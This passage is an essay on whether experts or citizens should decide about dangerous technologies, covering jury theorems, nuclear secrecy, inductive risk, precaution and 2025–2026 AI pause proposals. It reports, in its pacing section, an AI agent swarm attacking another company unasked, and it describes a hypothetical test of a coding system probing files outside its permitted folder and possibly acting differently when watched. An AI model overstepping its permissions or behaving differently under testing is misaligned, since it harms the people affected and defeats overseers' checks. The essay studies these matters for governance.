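But voters' errors are seldom independent, because voters read the same newspapers and listen to one another, as Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described in their account of availability cascades. Suppose everyone relies on the same news reports. On four questions in five the reports are sound, and each voter has a 60% chance of being right. On the fifth they mislead, and the chance falls to 35%. Each voter is still right 55% of the time overall. A majority of 101 voters is now right about 98% of the time when the reports are sound and almost never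 when they mislead, or about 78% of the time overall. However many people vote, that figure can't rise above 80%, because adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong when the reports mislead. If all the voters copy one neighbour, the majority is right 55% of the time, as often as the neighbour. Experts who trained together and use the same models have this problem too, so a large panel of them may be little more reliable than a few independent experts.

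Estlund believes there are "fatal obstacles" to applying the theorem to democracy, and he looks to discussion instead. Drawing on a remark of Aristotle's, he argues that the best student in a class would do better on a test by working with several other good students than by working alone, even though they lower the group's average ability. He notes that this doesn't show that everyone should have an equal vote, because a wise elite could learn from the public discussion and then vote by itself.

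In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argued that a group's judgement depends on how differently its members think as well as on how able each of them is. She drew on a proof by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page that, under certain conditions, a varied group of problem solvers does better than a group of the best individual solvers. The best solvers tend to approach a problem in similar ways and get stuck in the same place, while someone with another approach may find a way forward. Landemore argued that an elite chosen for one kind of ability would likewise have blind spots that none of its members could point out. Because nobody can know in advance which perspective will help with the next political problem, she concluded that the safest course is to include everyone, or a random sample when the group has to be small enough to talk.

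She also used a piece of arithmetic from Page about averaging estimates:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

If the correct figure is 5%, the two advisers who estimate a risk at 2% and 12% are off by 3 and 7 points, so their average squared error is (9 + 49)/2, or 29. Their average estimate, 7%, is off by 2 points, so its squared error is 4. The difference, 25, is the average squared distance between their estimates and the 7% average. Whenever members of a group disagree, their average estimate therefore has a smaller squared error than the members have on average, though it isn't necessarily better than the best member's estimate. If the correct figure were 1%, the first adviser would be off by 1 point and the average by 6.

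Landemore can draw only limited support from Hong and Page's result because it depends on two conditions. The solvers must all be reasonably capable, and they must agree on what counts as a better solution. Citizens arguing over how much danger to accept often disagree about what counts as better. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem does little more than restate its own assumptions. There is still a plausible reason to consult widely, since a resident may know that the evacuation road floods every spring and the reactor's designers may never think to ask. Whether groups of ordinary citizens can also weigh technical evidence should be tested by observing them do it.

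### Decisions made in minutes or in secret

All these arguments depend on citizens having time to decide and being able to find out what they are deciding about. Both conditions are harder to meet with nuclear weapons. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), Sterre van Buuren asks which limits on democratic control come from the weapons themselves and which from strategies governments have chosen. She counts a decision as democratic if citizens can control it through their representatives, through organisations such as parties and unions, or by taking part directly.

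In every nuclear-armed state for which information is available, only the executive, usually one person, can order the use of nuclear weapons. The standard justification is speed, since a leader may have only minutes between the detection of incoming missiles and their impact. Van Buuren points out that this applies only to retaliation. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to consider using nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, which is long enough to consult some members of the legislature. Even retaliation may not have to be immediate. Submarines can survive an attack and fire weeks later, and India has adopted a strategy of delayed retaliation. However, a government that waits risks leaving nobody with authority alive to give the order.

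The need for speed is therefore a weak argument for expert rule. The person who decides in those few minutes is normally an elected politician. It takes years to decide whether to build the weapons, how many to keep and when to threaten their use, and it also takes years to decide whether to license a new technology.

Secrecy does more damage, because citizens can't judge a policy they know nothing about. Dahl wrote in 1953 that secrecy had given a few people control over decisions that probably affected more lives than any old-fashioned authoritarian ruler had (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb*, 2016). Some secrets, such as how to build a bomb, are hard to avoid, but van Buuren reports that American officials also denied accidents and understated costs, and that US nuclear documents take 57 years on average to become public. By then, voters can no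 longer remove the officials responsible.

Deterrence works only if a leader who has privately decided never to use the weapons still appears willing to use them. As a result, voters who want deterrence but would never want the weapons used cannot know which candidate agrees with them. Van Buuren thinks governments could avoid much of this problem by relying on the weapons' existence alone to deter an enemy, though she grants that they could not be sure it would work.

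Democratic control is limited under any strategy, because a nuclear war may kill the voters and destroy the institutions that would hold the leader to account, and because most of the people it would harm can't vote in the country that starts it. She concludes that nuclear weapons can never be fully compatible with democracy, but that citizens could have far more control over them than they have now. By the same reasoning, democratic control of any technology that could cause an irreversible catastrophe has to come before its use, because the people who would hold an inquiry afterward may not survive.

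### People who have no vote

Political theorists have two main answers to who should have a say in a decision. The all-affected principle includes everyone the decision affects, and the all-subjected principle includes everyone it coerces. Van Buuren argues that a national electorate fails both tests for decisions about nuclear weapons. A nuclear war could disrupt the climate and cause famine in countries without them, and nuclear threats constrain people who never elected those making them. Citizens of allied countries may have little more say. In the 1980s the Dutch held the largest protests in their history against nuclear weapons, but new American ones secretly replaced the old ones on Dutch soil anyway.

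The difficulty also affects the break-even calculation. In the earlier example, a restriction was worth its cost if the probability of harm was above 5%. Suppose the deciding country pays the whole cost but would suffer only a quarter of the loss. Voters who counted only losses at home would then set the threshold at 20%. An adviser who put the risk at 12% would recommend the restriction for the world as a whole but advise the country against it.

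Voters sometimes protect outsiders while protecting themselves. Kennette Benedict, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, recounts that doctors in the 1950s found radioactive strontium from weapons tests in babies' teeth. Protests followed, including those of Women Strike for Peace, a network of some 50,000 women formed in 1961. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, which also protected people in countries that had no part in the negotiations. This worked because the fallout was also harming American children, and nothing similar happens when all of the harm falls abroad.

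Future people are in a worse position, since they can't protest or negotiate. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't overrule them. A commissioner with a veto would be a guardian in Dahl's sense, because future people could never dismiss the commissioner. Future people's interests are also open to dispute, since a catastrophe would harm them, but so might the lack of a medicine or an energy source that an earlier generation had banned.

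Dahl quoted Mill's view that people's interests are safe only when they can defend them. By that standard, the interests of foreigners and future people are unsafe under any national democracy. They would also be unsafe under rule by experts, because neither group could dismiss the experts. An expert body with members from many countries might take a wider view than one parliament, but so might several elected governments negotiating a treaty, and each country's voters could still remove the government that signed it.

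### Majorities that impose risks on minorities

A vote can also put most of the danger on a few of the people who took part. In 1987 the United States Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study for storing the country's most radioactive waste. Nevada had no nuclear power stations. The state's governor formally objected in 2002, and Congress overrode him. Each step followed democratic procedure, but Nevada had too few votes in Congress to block the decision.

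Christiano holds that a majority's authority comes from treating everyone publicly as an equal, so that authority ends when the majority takes away a minority's basic rights, and it weakens when the same group loses every time. On these grounds, a community that gets every dangerous plant because it is small and poor has a strong complaint, while one that gets a dangerous plant once, after a fair comparison of sites, may have none.

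Finland gave the local council a veto over hosting a permanent store for the country's spent nuclear fuel. In 2000 the municipality of Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear power station, voted to accept the store. Such a veto protects people near a proposed site, but if every community refuses, the waste stays where it is, and the people living beside it continue to bear a risk they may never have agreed to.

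## The case for dividing the work between experts and citizens

Many governments say they don't have to choose between experts and citizens because they give each a different job. Citizens and their representatives set the country's aims and decide how much risk to accept, while experts estimate probabilities and look for ways to achieve those aims. In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council advised federal agencies to keep the scientific assessment of a risk distinct from decisions about managing it. The European Union divides these jobs between institutions for food, with the European Food Safety Authority assessing the danger and the European Commission and the member states deciding what companies may sell.

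In the break-even formula, experts would estimate the probability of harm and the share of the loss that a restriction would prevent. Citizens would decide which losses count and how much each matters.

### Christiano's division of labour

Thomas Christiano, who based his argument for an equal vote on people's equal standing, also defends dividing the work this way. In a passage quoted in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Values Only Voting* (2017), he proposed that citizens choose their society's aims and legislators find the means. He developed the idea in a chapter of *Deliberative Systems* (2012), edited by John Parkinson and Jane Mansbridge. Aims include the tradeoffs between values and the limits on what the state may do. For example, voters might accept a slightly higher risk of a reactor accident in return for cheaper electricity, but forbid the government to build on any site without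 local consent. They choose between packages of aims by electing parties. Legislators then bargain over the packages, and officials work out the details with advice from specialists.

In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), Christiano argues that citizens should choose society's aims because there is no test of moral expertise that everyone accepts. Any official ranking of people's moral competence would publicly favour some people's interests over others'. People also learn about their own values and interests in everyday life, but they don't learn reactor physics that way. Christiano thinks a person's background biases their choice of aims much more than it biases a scientific theory, so an equal say matters more in choosing aims than in judging theories.

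Critics such as Jason Brennan object that voters know too little even for this. Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, accepts that between 30% and 60% of people get basic survey questions about politics wrong, but argues that they need not vote badly, because everyone relies on reasons that other people understand for them. A patient can act sensibly on a doctor's advice without being able to defend it. He also points to evidence that groups do better once they can vote. After the Voting Rights Act of 1965, for instance, Black southerners and poor whites regained much of the spending on schools and other services that they had lost when southern states took away their votes. This is weaker evidence for rare disasters, because nobody can see the yearly chance of a reactor accident fall from 2% to 1% in the way that parents can see a school improve.

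### What would make trust in experts reasonable

The arrangement can fail if officials and experts pursue their own aims instead of the public's, or if the people making decisions ignore the best available science. Christiano describes four safeguards against both failures: solidarity, overlapping understanding, competition and sanctions.

Solidarity means that experts share the aims of the people they advise. An engineer who belongs to an environmental group has a reason to give its other members an honest account of a reactor, even though they can't check her calculations. Political parties and interest groups bring together experts and citizens who share the same aims.

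A chain of people who each know part of the next person's subject connects specialists to everyone else. A physicist can explain a reactor's weakness to a safety analyst, who can explain most of it to a legislator's adviser, who can explain the main point to the legislator and to journalists. Each step loses some detail, and Christiano warns that this may be the detail a listener would need to choose between two rival theories. But people who understand part of a subject can also notice when a specialist's claims don't fit what they know.

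Competition gives each party's experts a reason to expose mistakes in the other parties' policies. People who make those mistakes also face sanctions. Scientists who defend a clear error lose standing among colleagues, legislators stop consulting advisers who prove unreliable, and voters can remove a government.

In Christiano's account, citizens also improve the experts' work. They can raise problems researchers had not thought to study and point out cases a theory fails to explain. He argues that if one social group pays for most of the research, the results are likely to reflect that group's interests.

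Snježana Prijić-Samaržija, a philosopher at the University of Rijeka, objected in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (2015) that these safeguards could all work without any citizen knowing it. She called this blind trust, and argued that a reliable system does not by itself justify making people obey decisions they have no reason to believe in. She said citizens need evidence that the experts deserve trust, such as their reputations or signs that rivals are checking them. Christiano conceded the point and now holds that citizens need reasonable confidence that the government is pursuing their aims, and that the safeguards can supply it. If a party relies on seriously deficient science, other experts will raise the alarm, so citizens may take some comfort when none do.

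That comfort is justified only if somebody can raise the alarm. If the companies developing a technology employ most of the people who understand it, few outsiders can follow the work, and insiders may lose their jobs for criticising it. Silence would then be weak evidence of safety. Christiano admits that parties and associations in his own society do not adequately represent everyone.

### What experts settle when they disagree

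Christiano compares the expert community to a filter. It rules out theories with little support among specialists, and politicians may act on any that remain. Their choice can be legitimate even if they have no good reason for preferring one acceptable theory to another. He thinks a lay person isn't justified in taking one side merely because more experts support it, unless nearly all of them do.

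If a legislature may act on any estimate with substantial support, it can sometimes justify opposite decisions. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of harm at 2%, another puts it at 12%, and both estimates have that support. If the expected harm outweighs the benefit once the probability passes 5%, the legislature could ban the technology or permit it and respect the science either way. This rule would still exclude an estimate of 90% that no serious researcher defends. But a government that already wants the technology can pick the lower estimate and say it is following expert advice.

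Competition limits this, since the opposition can cite the higher estimate. Public ignorance is also different from disagreement among experts. Guido Pincione and Fernando Tesón accused democracies of ignoring economists on the minimum wage, and Christiano replied that economists disagree about it. A parliament that acts on the less popular of two respectable estimates has not ignored the evidence, but it has had to make a choice that the division of labour was supposed to leave to experts.

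### Whether scientists can keep values out of their findings

The division also assumes that experts can estimate a danger without deciding how much it matters. Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, describes an older version of this assumption. Philosophers responding to the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s separated the discovery of an idea from its justification, and held that only reason and evidence should count in justifying it.

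The philosopher Richard Rudner attacked that position in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough to accept one. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, so accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgment. Someone testing a drug for a lethal dose of a poison should demand more evidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

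Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child needs more assurance than a vet treating a monkey, so no single verdict on the vaccine could suit both. If scientists instead reported the probability that the batch was safe, the doctor and the vet could each compare it with their own threshold.

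The division of labour depends on Jeffrey's reply, which lets experts supply the probability and citizens set the threshold. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%. His argument isn't decisive, because being 5% confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's own confidence. Douglas's objection, from 2000, is harder to answer. She argued that scientists make choices that can lead to foreseeable errors long before they reach a conclusion, when they select a method, classify their data and pick a model. Her main example was research on dioxin, a toxic chemical. Between 1978 and 1990, different pathologists examined the same slides of rats' livers and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who counts every borderline case as a tumour makes dioxin look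 more dangerous than one who counts none, so any probability calculated from the slides already depends on that choice.

Douglas argued that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but may never replace evidence, so scientists may not believe a claim just because it suits their politics.

Gregor Betz defended Jeffrey's side in 2013, arguing that scientists can hedge a finding until nobody could reasonably doubt it, for example by giving a range or saying only that an outcome is possible. If the pathologists disagree about the slides, they can report the results of both counts. A hedged finding may be less useful, but it leaves the value judgments to others. It is hard, though, to decide when to stop hedging. A risk of "between 0% and 100%" is beyond dispute but useless to a government, while a narrower range leaves out possibilities that somebody judged too remote to mention.

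Officials also want findings in a standard form. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls an outcome "likely" if its probability is at least 66%. An author unsure whether the probability is 60% or 70% has to decide whether to use the word, and may reasonably consider which mistake would do more harm. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that scientists who advise governments can't in practice avoid value judgments, because of how they have to communicate.

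### Value judgments in an AI safety test

An example shows which of these judgments a range can remove. Suppose a company has built an AI system that writes and runs computer programs, and has forbidden it to open files outside one folder. Testers give it 100 tasks that would be easier if it broke the rule, and it never does. A regulator will let the company release the system if it would break the rule on fewer than 4% of such tasks.

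If the true rate were exactly 4%, the chance of 100 clean runs would be 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%. Testers who tolerate a 5% chance of clearing a system at the limit would pass this one. Testers who tolerate only a 1% chance would require 113 clean runs. Both groups have the same evidence but differ over how bad it would be to release a system that breaks the rule, which is Rudner's point.

The testers could follow Jeffrey and give no verdict. They would report the 100 clean runs and add that the true rate is below about 3% at the 95% confidence level and below about 4.5% at the 99% level. The regulator could then decide which level to use.

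Suppose that in four runs the system listed the names of the forbidden files without opening any. Somebody has to decide whether that counts as breaking the rule. If it does, the observed rate is 4%, and the 95% upper limit rises from 3% to about 9%. The testers can report the results both ways, as Betz would advise. The wider range would show the regulator that there is a choice to make, but it wouldn't settle which count is right.

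The testers also chose the 100 tasks. They may have tried only mild temptations, or the system may behave differently in ordinary use. Trying harder to provoke violations takes time and money, so the testers had to decide how much a missed danger would matter before they had any results. A range calculated from the runs doesn't account for tests that nobody ran. The testers can describe what they left out, but a regulator may not be able to tell how much difference it makes.

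Inductive risk therefore doesn't rule out dividing the work, but experts need more instructions than the division suggests. A legislature could tell them in advance how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, and require them to report borderline cases both ways. Experts would still have to apply these instructions to cases the legislature had not foreseen.

### Values in the definition of the danger

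Before anyone can estimate a danger, someone has to define it. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2021) argued that existential risk researchers had built unusual values into how they defined their subject. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers did much to found the field, defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". His list of such catastrophes includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity, which means roughly the greatest possible economic productivity and control over nature. By this standard, humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe even if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology.

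Cremer and Kemp trace the definition to three beliefs: that it would be good for humans to develop into beings with better lives than ours, that people should maximise total well-being, and that effects on the far future can matter more than anything else. They call the combination the techno-utopian approach and think few people share it. In a survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of views that includes the second belief. They also cite a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. This doesn't show how many people outside the association would accept its ideas, which Cremer and Kemp say nobody knows.

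The definition can change a forecast even when nobody disputes the facts. Suppose two researchers agree that there is a 2% chance of human extinction and a further 10% chance that humanity survives but its technology stops advancing for good. If one counts only extinction and the other counts both outcomes, they will report risks of 2% and 12%. A government that took these as estimates of the same danger would wrongly conclude that the researchers disagree about how likely it is.

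Defenders of the field reply that people with very different values would reach the same priorities. Human extinction would kill some eight billion people, a catastrophe on almost any moral view. Concern for the future does not require exotic assumptions either. Someone might want only that eight billion ordinary humans go on living on Earth for another 100,000 years, and might give a future person 1% of the weight of a living one. If people live for 80 years, that future contains 1,250 generations, or ten trillion people. Even at 1%, they count as much as 100 billion living people, more than twelve times the present population. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that standard cost-benefit analysis would justify much more American spending on preventing catastrophes even if it counted only people alive today.

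Cremer and Kemp anticipated part of this objection and kept their answer in the 2024 version of their paper. They argued that many moral views give reasons to care about extinction but need not all recommend the same policies. Agreement is strongest on measures that make extinction less likely and require only modest sacrifices. People can still disagree about permanently banning a powerful technology. Someone who wants humanity to survive might welcome the ban, while someone who counts stagnation as an existential catastrophe might think it as bad as the danger it prevents. But the broad definition of existential catastrophe also covers outcomes that most people would dread, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny, so considering only extinction would leave out dangers that the public may want counted.

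Cremer and Kemp recommend that researchers study extinction separately from the question of which futures are good, and that they state their moral assumptions. They also want the public to help judge the policies that come out of the research. The first two steps would restore the division of labour between experts and citizens, because experts would forecast only extinction and leave citizens to say what else they fear.

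### Who frames the question

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, would involve citizens earlier. In *Technologies of Humility* (2003), she argued that official risk analysis tends to focus on what experts can measure and neglect how they framed the problem. She wanted the public to discuss what a technology is for, who might gain or be hurt, and how anyone can know. A ministry that starts by asking how likely a new reactor is to melt down, for instance, has skipped the question of whether the country needs one. Her approach directly addresses the kind of problem Cremer and Kemp describe, because citizens would help define the danger before experts estimated it. It helps less with problems inside the safety test, such as how to classify the four borderline runs. And a discussion that can reopen every assumption may never end, which would help anyone who benefits from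 delay.

*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, argued that scholars had done much to show why more people should take part in technical decisions, but had said too little about where participation should stop. Collins and Evans proposed that anyone may join the political side of a decision, while only people with relevant expertise should judge its technical side. This expertise need not involve a degree. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive caesium fell on hill farms in Cumbria, in northern England. Government scientists first expected restrictions on sheep sales to last about three weeks, because they relied on knowledge of how caesium behaves in clay soils, but the hills were mostly peat. The local farmers knew how their sheep grazed and how the land varied, but the scientists largely ignored them. Collins and Evans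 argued that the farmers belonged in the technical discussion because of what they knew, not because the decision affected them.

Collins and Evans later proposed a committee of natural and social scientists that would report how strongly experts agree on a question. Politicians could overrule a consensus, but would have to do so openly. When estimates run from 2% to 12%, such a committee could stop a minister from presenting either figure as settled science. Jasanoff objected that there is no neutral way to decide who has relevant expertise, because that depends on how one frames the problem. Engineers are the experts if the question is whether a reactor will melt down, but people who drive the evacuation road know something engineers don't about whether the neighbours could get away in time.

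Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, describe how experts and citizens could share the work without strictly dividing it. They discuss who should choose the rules that an AI system follows, and break that choice into identifying the relevant reasons, judging the strength of each, and combining them into a verdict. Citizens and experts could both take part in a single step. For example, the public might list the reasons and experts could add any that were missing. Experts might also have a veto over particular reasons, but this would need oversight because they could use it to exclude the public's values.

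The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk would have experts on each side present their case and question their opponents before a jury of citizens. Her book *Politics and Expertise* (2021) revives the science court, which the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in 1967. Kantrowitz wanted scientists to be the judges and to rule only on facts. Pamuk would give the decision to the citizens and let them consider what to do as well as what is true, because she doubts that anyone can separate the two questions. In the AI test, an opponent could ask why the testers ignored the four borderline runs and whether they had tried stronger temptations. In a dispute about existential risk, cross-examination could reveal that the 2% and 12% figures referred to different events.

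An adversarial hearing can also mislead a jury. It gives both sides equal time, so a claim that few specialists accept may seem as well supported as one that nearly all of them accept. Christiano doubted that lay people can pick the right side of a technical dispute at all. A report on the strength of the consensus, as Collins and Evans propose, would help with the first problem. The second matters less if the jury doesn't have to pick a side. Jurors who hear good arguments for both 2% and 12% can ask what the consequences of each mistake would be and who would bear them, although how well citizens do this needs to be tested. The organisers would still have to choose the advocates and the question, and if they asked only how to make a technology safe, the jury could not answer that the country should do without it.

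## The case for restricting a technology before the danger is proven

Whoever decides whether to restrict a technology must also decide how much evidence of danger to require. Supporters of precaution argue that a credible warning is enough when the possible harm is vast and irreversible. Regulators can usually learn how dangerous a product is by counting the people it injures, and then restrict it. But if a technology could end civilisation, the first conclusive proof might be the catastrophe itself, and by then a restriction would be useless. Waiting can also make a restriction harder to impose, because companies keep investing and customers come to depend on what they sell.

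### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that each version has to specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be, and what the remedy is. Depending on these choices, a version may be close to common sense or may forbid most new technologies.

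The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations environment conference in 1992. Under the declaration, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for postponing" cost-effective measures against environmental harm. A government may still refuse to act because a measure costs too much or the evidence is flimsy. Anyone who uses the break-even formula already follows the declaration's rule, since the formula can justify a restriction when the probability of harm is only 5%.

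Strong versions of the precautionary principle require action, and many also shift the burden of proof. In the Wingspread Statement of 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists said that whoever proposes an activity should have to show that it is safe. Governments already require this for new medicines. *The need for a new narrative*, a paper on the website of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, goes further and argues that existential risks should not be traded off against other objectives. Taken literally, that means even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would outweigh any benefit. A strong version therefore needs some rule for deciding which warnings count.

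### Jonas and the worse prophecy

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas made the classic argument for strong precaution in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that when predictions about a powerful technology conflict, people should pay more attention to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss. Modern technology takes a few enormous steps, so it can tolerate fewer mistakes than evolution, which takes many small ones. Technologies also gather momentum, so people who freely take the first step may be unable to avoid the next.

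Jonas also held that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity, which includes people who are not yet born and cannot agree to the bet, although any action puts other people's interests at some risk. He allowed that a statesman may risk everything to escape a supreme evil, but not to gain a supreme good. On this view, the hope that AI will cure diseases could not justify even a small risk of extinction. The fear that a dictatorship will build AI first is a different kind of reason because it concerns avoiding an evil, but it would meet Jonas's standard only if the dictatorship's victory were about as bad as extinction.

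Hans Jonas defended people whose warnings do not come true. They speak up to prevent the disaster, he argued, so "to have been wrong may be their merit". This defense is fair to someone whose warning led to a successful restriction, but it would equally excuse someone who had no evidence. And if the more pessimistic prediction always prevails, anyone can win an argument by predicting something worse.

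Jonas doubted that democracies would accept large sacrifices for future people, and he thought a well-meaning and well-informed tyranny might impose them more easily. Such a tyranny would be guardianship, with the dangers Dahl described. Other supporters of precaution have wanted the public to have more control.

### What people now demand for AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, released a Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass people at nearly every mental task. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories want to prohibit its development until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers would proceed "safely and controllably". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter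 65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

The Statement puts the burden of proof on developers and explicitly requires public consent to lift the ban, but not to impose it. It also gives experts a veto, because lifting the ban requires broad consensus among them. If their estimates of the danger still differ by a factor of ten, the ban continues whatever the public wants. The Statement does not specify how to measure public consent or expert consensus.

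Employees of the leading AI companies asked for much less in "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted (thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*) that they wanted governments to prepare these tools and were not asking for a slowdown yet. This is weak precaution, because preparing to slow development is a small burden compared with slowing it. The request also responds to competition between the companies, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*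 (2026) likened to a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows down alone falls behind. The signatories did not make public consent a condition.

By September Amodei wanted AI development to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could hijack computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models, but outside evaluators would check their safeguards,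 firms in democratic countries would agree on limits, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. He wrote that society must have a say and that slowing down would leave more time for public debate, but he did not make that debate a condition of slowing down.

Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the ban would be permanent, and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives further details. The bill covers AI that surpasses people in most fields and AI that could destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The House version would also pause work on any system whose training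 takes at least 10²⁵ computing operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules. Officials would therefore determine when the pause ended. The bill has no separate test of public consent, although elected representatives would have to pass it and a later Congress could repeal even a permanent ban.

In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people might lose control of AI that improved itself without limits, and urged the industry to leave its "default path". Common Dreams quoted the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, who objected that Wang had proposed nothing definite. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate a deal with China while society considered what to do next. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI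 and a ban on superintelligence, and Sanders urged the new Democratic majority to pass both.

Amodei still rejected a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier. For the speed limit, he recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

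On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. The company wrote that "society must answer" what the right limit is, but did not propose how. The same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), includes his view that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. Of all these proposals, only the 2025 Statement formally requires the public's agreement.

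### When avoiding the worst outcome is reasonable

All these demands depend on giving great weight to a very bad outcome that may not happen. The most extreme rule of this kind, which decision theorists call maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. As a general rule it is absurd. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone in New York with a dull job who is offered a much better one in Chicago but would have to fly there. Under maximin, he should stay in New York because the plane might crash.

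In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapted conditions from John Rawls to try to identify when the rule makes sense. The decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and find some possible outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner added that these outcomes must be realistic, so that people cannot justify a ban by inventing a disaster. The man in New York fails most of these conditions because he knows that crashes are rare and badly wants the better job.

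AI probably meets the condition on probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner who helped to develop the technology behind current AI, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%. Other experts give far lower figures, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such forecasts are too weak to guide policy. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government, warned in November that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, but said it was "highly uncertain" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

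However, campaigners who quote Hinton's figure have a weaker case for using Gardiner's argument. If 10–20% is reliable, the ordinary break-even calculation is enough to justify a costly restriction. If it is unreliable, it is evidence only that a well-qualified person takes the danger seriously. Amodei objects to treating the probability as fixed, because it depends on how carefully companies build AI. He thinks what matters is how much of the danger a particular restriction would remove.

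The condition on gains is harder to meet. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Patients like him have a great deal to gain above any guaranteed minimum. How much they would lose depends on how broad the restriction is. The Future of Life Institute argues that AI tools can bring great benefits without superintelligence. If so, a ban on superintelligence alone comes fairly close to meeting Gardiner's condition. The House bill's pause would sacrifice more of the benefits, because it would stop work on many systems far short of superintelligence. Its threshold of 10²⁵ operations is about half of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, a 2023 model.

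Nearly everyone would find human extinction unacceptable. But maximin compares worst outcomes, so it supports a restriction only if the restriction guarantees something better. If the United States stopped and another country carried on carelessly, the worst outcome would still be extinction. This risk is one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause. Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) replied that the American lead over China makes the worry manageable, and that Amodei should say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. A lead could make a temporary pause less dangerous, but only a restriction that binds every capable developer could meet the maximin standard.

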